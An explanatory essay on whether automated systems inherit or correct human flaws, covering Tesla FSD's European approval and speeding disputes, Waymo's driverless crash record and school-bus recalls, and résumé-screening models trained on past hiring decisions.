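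### Stop signs and crashes in Tesla's European tests

Tesla also had trained safety drivers supervise FSD on set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen between June and November 2025. The cars went through more than 230,000 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crossing. They passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests at stop signs, or 92.9 percent. Of the 24 kinds of test, only keeping out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate.

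A test counted as a failure only if the safety driver took over, so a pass did not necessarily mean that FSD had come to a full stop. Tesla's criteria call for a takeover when it is necessary to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. A strict safety driver would have braked before every rolling stop, but one who let the car creep over the line at an empty junction would have recorded a pass. If every pass was a full stop, FSD would have got rid of nearly all of the human habit, given Elluswamy's figure of 0.5 percent for people. It is also impossible to tell from the pass rate whether the 191 failures were rolling stops, missed signs or failures to give way, and Tesla reports no pass rate for people driving the same routes.

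The crash figures are more favourable to FSD, but they have gaps that Tesla itself lists. Its comparisons across the whole fleet separate motorways from smaller roads. They do not adjust for:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and the state of the road surface
- time of day and lighting
- the difficulty of the situation, such as roadworks or turns across traffic

Any of these could influence when drivers switch FSD on, so Tesla describes the results as associations rather than estimates of FSD's effect.

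Tesla found that its cars in North America had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking, depending on the type of road. The advantage is smaller against European drivers of similarly equipped Teslas. On motorways, the American FSD cars had 0.118 major collisions per million miles and the European drivers had 0.117. On local streets, the figures were 0.597 and 0.619, a difference that could easily be chance. FSD did better on the roads in between. This comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage, because manually driven Teslas crash less in Europe than in America, but it is closer to what European regulators need to know.

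Tesla's European test cars drove about a million miles on FSD without a collision that the company attributed to the software. The operators drove nearly twice that distance by hand and had no collisions either. Ordinary European owners would have about 0.25 major collisions per million miles on the same mix of roads. So even if FSD were no safer than those owners, it would have had a 78 percent chance of driving a million miles without a major collision.

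### Why the Dutch authority said yes

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW spent more than 18 months assessing the system, including over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads and more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It compared FSD with recent Teslas that lack the system and meet European safety rules. This is a much fairer baseline than the average American car, which Tesla used for its disputed "10 times safer" claim.

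RDW attributes the system's safety to its strict monitoring of the driver. In April, RDW described FSD as safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it described FSD as at least as safe as them. Outsiders cannot check either statement in detail, because RDW does not disclose manufacturers' commercially sensitive information.

RDW now requires safety reports from Tesla every month instead of every year. In its June explanation, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". On average, European owners driving recent Teslas themselves would have about four major collisions over that distance. The record is encouraging if RDW counts every major collision as relevant, but in the explanation it neither defined the term nor said how often the cars broke the speed limit.

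Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, approved FSD in June 2026. Its minister gave a typical reason for deployment, saying that the system reacts faster and more consistently than people in certain situations (*Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Estonia approved it despite worries about speeding, because the driver remains responsible, according to Claims Journal. Tesla defends the offset in the same way. Its position, as summarised in InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

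This defence is hard to reconcile with the case for the system. Regulators accept the system partly because it should make up for human weaknesses, but then rely on the driver to stop it from speeding.

### The objections from Finland, Sweden and ETSC

Traficom's overall view of FSD is positive, and it does not dispute the safety benefits. It is concerned about the offset, which in its assessment "enables intentional speeding". Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, said speeding is very common in Finland and may therefore be very common with this system too.

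The Swedish Transport Administration went further and recommended a vote against approval if its objections were not met, Just Auto reports. A spokesperson expected Sweden's representative to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. The representative comes from a different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, which had not yet settled its position.

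According to newmobility.news, Tesla owners cited the company's safety report in letters lobbying for approval, and Norway's road authority replied that the report's statistics were "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident figures.

In April, ETSC asked RDW to publish its evidence. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC argued that research had found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, which the EU already requires. It also asked how RDW had dealt with the American investigations into FSD and the risk that drivers would trust the system too much. By September, ETSC was calling on governments to reject both speed functions, and it argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset is illegal.

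### Matching traffic or keeping to the limit

Tesla's best argument for exceeding the limit, which Traficom reports, is that a car keeping strictly to it could disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. Other drivers may brake sharply behind it or take risks to overtake. On this view, the danger comes from differences in speed between vehicles, so matching the surrounding traffic is safer than keeping to the limit.

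Tesla's speed study compares speeds, not crashes, so it does not test whether cars that hold the limit in faster traffic crash more or less often than cars that keep up with it. A test would need crash rates for both groups on the same kinds of road.

The argument for matching the speed of traffic is most plausible on motorways, where nearly all potential collisions are between vehicles moving in the same direction. It is much weaker on residential streets. Matching the speed of the car in front does not protect a child who steps off the pavement, because the relevant speed difference is between the car and the child.

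*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), by the Belgian road-safety group johanna.be, cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit by a car at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

The faster car is also more likely to hit the pedestrian. If a car takes one second to begin braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops from 30 km/h in about 13 metres. A car that started at 44 km/h travels 12 metres before its brakes act, and is still doing about 42 km/h where the slower car stops. A computer may react in half a second, but the faster car would still be doing 37 km/h where the slower one stops.

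If many cars match the speed of the vehicles around them, they also help keep traffic at whatever speed the human drivers have set, whereas cars that kept to the limit would slow some of the drivers behind them. A study of single cars would miss this effect.

### The Brussels test

In July 2026 johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 with FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days, mostly to see how it behaved where people walk and cycle. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), the testers set the speed offset to zero and switched off contextual maximum speed, so neither function could explain any speeding.

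The car still broke the 30 km/h limit on 16 of the 29 stretches of road tested in Brussels, where its top speeds averaged 44 km/h across those 16. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 home zones, residential streets where people on foot have priority. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the driver had to stop several attempts. But the group found FSD generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

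On about 90 percent of the stretches tested, the screen showed a limit that was too high. Sometimes the car recognised the 30 km/h sign, displayed it briefly and then went back to showing 50. This points more to a fault in how the software decides which limit applies than to a habit copied from people. Drivers may ignore a 30 sign they have just read, but they seldom mistake it for a 50, so in that respect the error looks like a new flaw. The network may also have learned to drive fast on such streets from people who do, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

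When the car displays the wrong speed limit, a driver who trusts it can hardly correct the car's speed, which undermines the argument that the driver is responsible. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, quotes a spokesman for the Flemish transport department who put the driver's responsibility at 100 percent.

Tesla's own tests on similar streets had very different results. FSD passed 196 of 199 tests in what Tesla calls living streets, where pedestrians also have priority. Tesla tested in different cities from the Belgian group and also used a different measure. It counted interventions by safety drivers, while the Belgian group compared the car's speed with the legal limit.

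The Belgian test was small, with one car, one software version and roads that the group chose, so it cannot show how often FSD speeds across Europe. It also did not compare FSD with human drivers, so FSD may have broken the limit more or less often than the people who regularly drive on those streets. RDW told Reuters that it would assess the report in context, and Tesla did not respond to the news agency's request for comment.

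### A smaller offset and a possible vote

Tesla has since made some concessions. In October it offered to rename the system, and Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). The European version is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla requested, including a cut in the maximum margin above the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

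With a 10 percent margin, a car that reads the signs correctly can drive at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, instead of 45. That removes most of the room for deliberate speeding that worried Traficom, but the smaller margin does not fix the fault from the Brussels test. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h limit for 50, and Tesla still calculates the margin from the detected limit, the software could drive at 55 km/h.

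The committee has repeatedly put off a decision. In May it heard RDW's case but did not vote, and Nordic regulators asked about speeding and winter safety, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026). Many expected a vote on 6 October, but none took place. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting has moved from 1 December to 15 December and that its draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. Nearly a dozen countries have already followed the Netherlands in approving the system.

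The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before it can get EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). If the system still has contextual speed after those changes and the committee approves it, the Commission will have to write rules for all carmakers on when a car may break the speed limit because the drivers around it do.

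## Waymo's driverless taxis: a crash record measured against human drivers

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis, which served 11 American metropolitan areas by May 2026, according to Reuters. No driver is there to brake when the software makes a mistake, so Waymo's crash figures measure the system itself, unlike Tesla's figures for supervised driving. Waymo says it designed its software to reduce or eliminate the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, impaired driving and distraction.

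### Imitation with a penalty for collisions

Waymo's researchers also trained software on recordings of human driving, but they added a second source of instruction. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. Dangerous moments are rare in such recordings, and a model that only copies people gets no direct information about which outcomes are bad. The team therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions in a simulator and receives a score for the results. Training searched for the driving that maximised

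score in the simulator + λ × log-probability of what the human driver did,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The score could only fall below zero, never rise above it. The car lost points whenever it came within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road, and it lost more the closer it got. At 40 centimetres from another car, for example, the penalty was 0.6 points.

A separate model picked out the most difficult clips by estimating the likelihood of a collision or near miss. On these, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to over 38 percent fewer failures (hitting something or leaving the road) than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the combination, and its cars swerved and accelerated abruptly. One weakness of the test is that the simulated traffic only replayed recorded movements, so other drivers never reacted to the car.

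The score in this experiment covered collisions and road edges but not traffic law. A car that rolled through a stop sign at an empty junction would lose no points, and the imitation term would favour rolling if the recorded drivers had done it. Such training can reduce crashes below the human level and still preserve human habits that look harmless.

The experiment is four years old, and Waymo has since changed its system. Waymo (2023) called its technology "ML-primary", meaning that it relies mainly on machine learning, and its driving "smooth and human-like". According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outsider's summary, the company's account of December 2025 describes a foundation model (one large general model) that serves as driver, simulator and critic. A critic could penalise illegal manoeuvres as well as crashes, but the name is not enough to tell which habits it penalises.

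### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
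| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on charts. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the number of crashes behind each rate, with the human rate treated as exact. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on only 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

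The human rates take some work to construct. Waymo's method has five main parts:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and yearly mileage from state records for the counties where its taxis operate, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts.
3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A taxi fleet's record is of the second kind, so the human rate has to be too.
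4. It compares like with like on severity, for example airbag crashes with airbag crashes. It includes every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a moving or stopped Waymo, whoever was at fault, but leaves out Waymos in parking spaces, as police data do.
5. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of those that people never report to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32 percent.

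The fifth step is the easiest to question because it uses a national estimate to raise the human rate. With this correction, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over Waymo's distance, and Waymo had about 183, which gives the 82 percent reduction. Without the correction, the human rate is 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, or about 695 crashes, and the reduction is 74 percent. Waymo does not apply the correction to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

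Location has a bigger effect on the human rate. On this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Comparing Waymo with a national average would therefore make the taxis look better or worse depending on where they drove.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million driverless miles. They work for Waymo, but the company publishes its mileage and crash lists so that others can check the results.

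The insurers' institute IIHS did its own analysis with different rules. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 percent of 736 crashes from all driverless-car companies qualified, and 64 of those involved Waymos with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes than people and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches the company's own. The results for all reportable crashes varied more, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

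### Which human flaws the record covers

Crash reports don't record the crashes avoided because no driver was drunk or drowsy, but the types of crash that did occur give some indication. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about 72 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, while Waymo had 2. Drunk and drowsy drivers often run off the road without hitting anyone else, so replacing them with a computer should greatly reduce such crashes. Waymo also had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

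Rear-end crashes fell least, from 169 to 88, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers were probably at fault in most of the remaining ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe rear-end crashes of all driverless companies and found that for every 100 driverless cars hit from behind, about 12 hit the vehicle in front. Among human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal.

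Waymo's four-fifths reduction in injury crashes also seems too large to come from attention and sobriety alone. In a 2020 study, IIHS expected that removing such lapses would prevent a third of crashes. The larger reduction suggests that Waymo's cars also take fewer risks, likely in part because Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. The comparison is rough because the 2020 study used a different set of crashes.

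Waymo says deaths are too rare for a meaningful comparison with human drivers over the miles it has driven so far, so it counts them together with serious injuries. As a partial substitute, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how the software would have driven in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations could not show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of a different kind.

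### Objections to the baseline

The human crash rate includes crashes by drunk drivers, texting drivers and people in old cars. A driverless taxi could have a lower rate and still be worse than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Waymo addresses the age of the cars by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

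Waymo's answer on sobriety is weaker. The company says the purpose is to measure the effect on roads as they are, including drunk drivers, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Both points are fair, but they don't provide a comparison with sober drivers. Before releasing software, Waymo does test it against a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but that comparison uses simulated conflicts and doesn't produce a crash rate.

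Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless cars in crashes were unoccupied, and that this accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply for the overall result, but the injury figure alone is still lower partly because some of the cars were empty.

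Waymo concedes that it cannot adjust for the time of day, because its data on human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more per mile late at night, so the comparison makes the taxis look worse than they are if they drive a larger share of their miles at that time than human drivers, and better if they drive a smaller share.

The companies also write the crash descriptions that outsiders rely on. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, even though it was instructed to judge by the contact alone. This problem is smaller for researchers who use injuries and airbag deployments, which companies report in separate fields.

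Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates leave out dangerous conduct that does not end in a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In Georgia in autumn 2025, a Waymo stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA (2025), the car crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and went down the other side past the stop arm.

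Waymo traced the problem to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and to a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, which it released on 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a stationary Waymo as blocking the bus, so the car moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

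Engineers did not choose this result when they chose the feature. The cause looks like a new flaw rather than a habit copied from human drivers. People also pass school buses illegally, but they do so because they are impatient or not looking, and few of them stop first and then leave to get out of the bus's way.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no rate for human drivers or Waymos, so it doesn't show which do so more often. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to the company. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software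 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Education Week (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by January 2026, some of them after the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of these violations in detail. On the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

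The car had stopped correctly, and the decisive mistake came from a person advising it live, not from its training data. The mistake was not unusual, since five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. An automated system that consults people when it is unsure will sometimes adopt their errors.

It is not yet clear how many of the later incidents had this cause. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is at an early stage and not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour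 des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

Two other federal matters are harder to link to human habits. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they could drive past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Attentive people seldom do that, so this is probably another new flaw. NHTSA is also investigating a January collision near a school in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). A careful human driver might have slowed down more, or might also have hit the child.

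### Cars that drive more assertively

Early Waymo taxis yielded so readily that they held up traffic, but by 2025 people in San Francisco were noticing a change. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had finished crossing, as impatient drivers do.

The company did this on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive ones became disruptive in a busy city. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) includes his example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. A person would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and now a Waymo will too. Ludwick defends this design choice, which reproduces a human habit, by arguing that traffic rules can conflict,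 since obstructing the road is also wrong.

Other reports are harder to classify. Police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. The software may have missed the sign, had a wrong map or learned the manoeuvre from people. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a junction without stopping completely. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, and one second-hand story is little evidence against that. If the story is true, the rolling stop could be a flaw inherited from human drivers, one that a penalty for collisions would not remove.

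Some of the rude behaviour predates the push for assertiveness. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in 2024 a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos that drove on when he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Nobody counted how many human drivers failed to stop for him. The cars may have copied human drivers who don't stop, or the software may have correctly predicted that he would wait.

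So far the assertive cars do not seem to crash more. Waymo's first 71.1 million driverless miles, completed before July 2025, included 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200 million miles included about 46, or 0.23 per million. Waymo expanded into new areas and updated its software many times over that period, so the drop does not show that assertive driving is safer. But any harm from assertive driving was too small to stop the overall rate from halving.

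## Résumé screening trained on an employer's own past decisions

Hiring mistakes are harder to count than car crashes, because a recruiter who rejects a good applicant seldom finds out. Many employers now use software to score job applications, often after training it on their own hiring records. The case for using it is that recruiters are prejudiced and inconsistent, and favour the kinds of people they already know. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) quotes the head of HireVue, a company that analyses video interviews, on what automation did for its customers: "You weren't going back to the same old places".

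### Discrimination and inconsistency among recruiters

Researchers measure discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names. Differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap, because the names were assigned at random.

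The gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. It would be 4.0 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and 0.2 points at a company one below. Men and women did about equally well overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. Screening software trained on one company's decisions therefore learns that company's bias rather than the national average.

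*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) has better evidence than such experiments on whether recruiters in the same company agree with each other, because its data come from a large American company that assigned applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency let through 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th, after adjustment for the type, level and location of the job. Being strict did not help the company, since the applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to get the job after an interview. Recruiters also work fast. The paper cites a study of hiring for software jobs in which the median time spent on a résumé was 31 seconds.

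Two further field experiments support the rationale. Mallory Avery and co-authors found that evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones, and that the gap closed when they saw scores from an AI tool. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did. So software can judge applicants better than people do, but this is harder when the software learned from the recruiters it is meant to improve on.

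### Amazon's experimental tool

The best-known failure is Amazon's. Dastin, a Reuters reporter, based the account on interviews with five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built software to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. It trained the models on patterns in résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

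By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the system did not rate men and women neutrally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

If Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, penalising "women's" would not have helped a model predict hiring, even if most applicants were men. Either women in the records had succeeded less often, or the models rewarded similarity to past applicants, who were mostly men. Dastin does not specify which outcome the models predicted, so it is unclear whether they reproduced recruiters' prejudice or only the make-up of the applicant pool.

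Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. To see why, suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and prejudiced recruiters hire 10 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women. Half of the men and a fifth of the women use the word "executed", which has nothing to do with ability.

- Of the 350 people who use the word, the recruiters hire 25 men and 5 women, or 8.6 percent.
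- Of the 650 who don't, they hire 25 men and 20 women, or 6.9 percent.

A model with no information about sex will still learn to prefer "executed". One such word makes little difference, but many small differences can add up in a model with 50,000 terms. Engineers can spot "women's" and delete it, but they may overlook "executed" because it looks harmless.

Accounts conflict on how Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has published how far the tool lowered women's scores, or how Amazon's recruiters rated the same people, so the case shows that the tool was biased, but not whether it was more biased than the recruiters. The tool also often recommended unqualified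 people, with results close to random, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

### A model that chose better than the recruiters

A similar tool did much better at another large company, which was hiring software engineers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes how the company trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The model could use over a million variables, such as degrees, former employers and the words in the résumé, but generally not names or demographic data. It was trained to predict whether the company had made the applicant an offer. Applicants whom recruiters had rejected without an interview counted as failures, just like those who had failed the interview, so the training target included any prejudice among the recruiters.

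Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, then tested the model in a randomised experiment:

1. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer.
2. The equivalent of a coin flip divided these 800 into two groups. Everyone in one group automatically got an interview. The other group went to the company's recruiters, who did not know about the model.
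3. The interviewers did not know that there was an experiment, or whether a person or the model had picked the applicant in front of them.

The recruiters interviewed about 50 percent of their group. In the automatic group, about 80 percent had an interview, and the rest withdrew, usually because they had taken another job. The additional 30 percent were people the model had approved and the recruiters would have rejected. Dividing the additional offers by the additional interviews gives a success rate of 37 percent for these people, which amounts to about 11 more offers for every 100 applicants in the automatic group.

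These applicants were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the model and the recruiters approved. About 87 percent of those who received an offer accepted it, also a higher rate than usual. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. This measure is crude, although colleagues had to review all the code. Interviewers rated them higher on leadership and cultural fit, but not on general aptitude.

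The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience. Although it had learned from the recruiters' decisions, it was less biased than they were.

Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. Recruiters might usually reject applicants from an obscure college, for example, but occasionally let one through because of their mood or because a more lenient one was on duty. In other settings averaging removes such random errors, but here they served as an accidental experiment, because the model could learn from the recorded results of those interviews that the recruiters had been too harsh.

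The random assignment is strong evidence that the model found good people whom the recruiters would have missed. The evidence for why it did so is weaker. The paper's introduction states that the gains came mainly from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but in the 2020 draft the section on the role of noise is only a heading. The draft also leaves blank the comparison between the model's choices and the people whom only the recruiters wanted, which would be the most direct test of the model against the recruiters. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 does not list the paper among his selected publications or his papers under review.

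### The applicants nobody interviewed

Accidental experiments matter because an employer never learns how most of the people it rejects would have done. The company that Li and colleagues studied received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, interviewed 5.4 percent of the applicants and hired 0.6 percent. Nobody knows how the other 84,000 or so would have done in an interview. A recruiter finds out from the interview if she let a weak applicant through, but when she rejects a strong one, she gets no evidence that she should judge similar applicants differently.

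Engineers have to decide what to do about these missing outcomes. One common method counts everyone without an interview as a failure, as the model in Cowgill's experiment did. Another trains the model only on people who had an interview. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Familiar college | Unfamiliar college |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interviews | 100 | 10 |
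| Hires | 20 | 4 |
| Hires per applicant | 2% | 0.4% |
| Hires per interview | 20% | 40% |

A model that counts rejected applicants as failures rates the familiar college five times as highly as the other college, while a model trained only on interviewed applicants rates it half as highly as the other. Li and colleagues trained only on interviewed applicants, because counting rejections as failures assumes that the recruiter was right to reject them.

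Training on interviews has its own weaknesses. Ten interviews is a small sample, so the 40 percent may be luck. The recruiters may also have picked the ten best applicants from the unfamiliar college, using something in the résumés that the data don't include. Li and colleagues tested for this. If recruiters were good at spotting such hidden quality, the strict ones, who let fewer people through, should have had better interviewees, but they did not.

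The gap in the records also distorts tests of the finished model. Engineers who check it against old decisions count it as an error when the model picks a good applicant whom the recruiters rejected. Cowgill (2019) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that a model which corrects human bias will therefore fit the historical data less well than one which copies it. An employer that buys the tool that best matches its past decisions may be buying the one that best reproduces its biases.

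### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

An employer can make exceptions on purpose instead of waiting for recruiters to make them by accident. Li and colleagues compared a model that did this with one that didn't. Both started with the company's interviews from 2016 and 2017, then chose among nearly 40,000 people who applied from January 2018 to April 2019, updating their predictions after every 100 applicants.

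The standard model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

The uncertainty is larger for people who differ more from those in the training data. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 20 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15 percent with an uncertainty of 6, the standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which brings their scores to 23.9 and 26.8, so it selects the second for an interview and uses the result to update its predictions. As more people like the second applicant are interviewed, the bonus shrinks and their selection depends more on those results.

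| Who chooses | Interviews that lead to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic and 34 percent were women. The standard model made the company's interviews about three times as productive but more than halved the share that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model was nearly as productive and more than doubled that share. Both chose more women than the recruiters did, contrary to what Amazon's experience would suggest.

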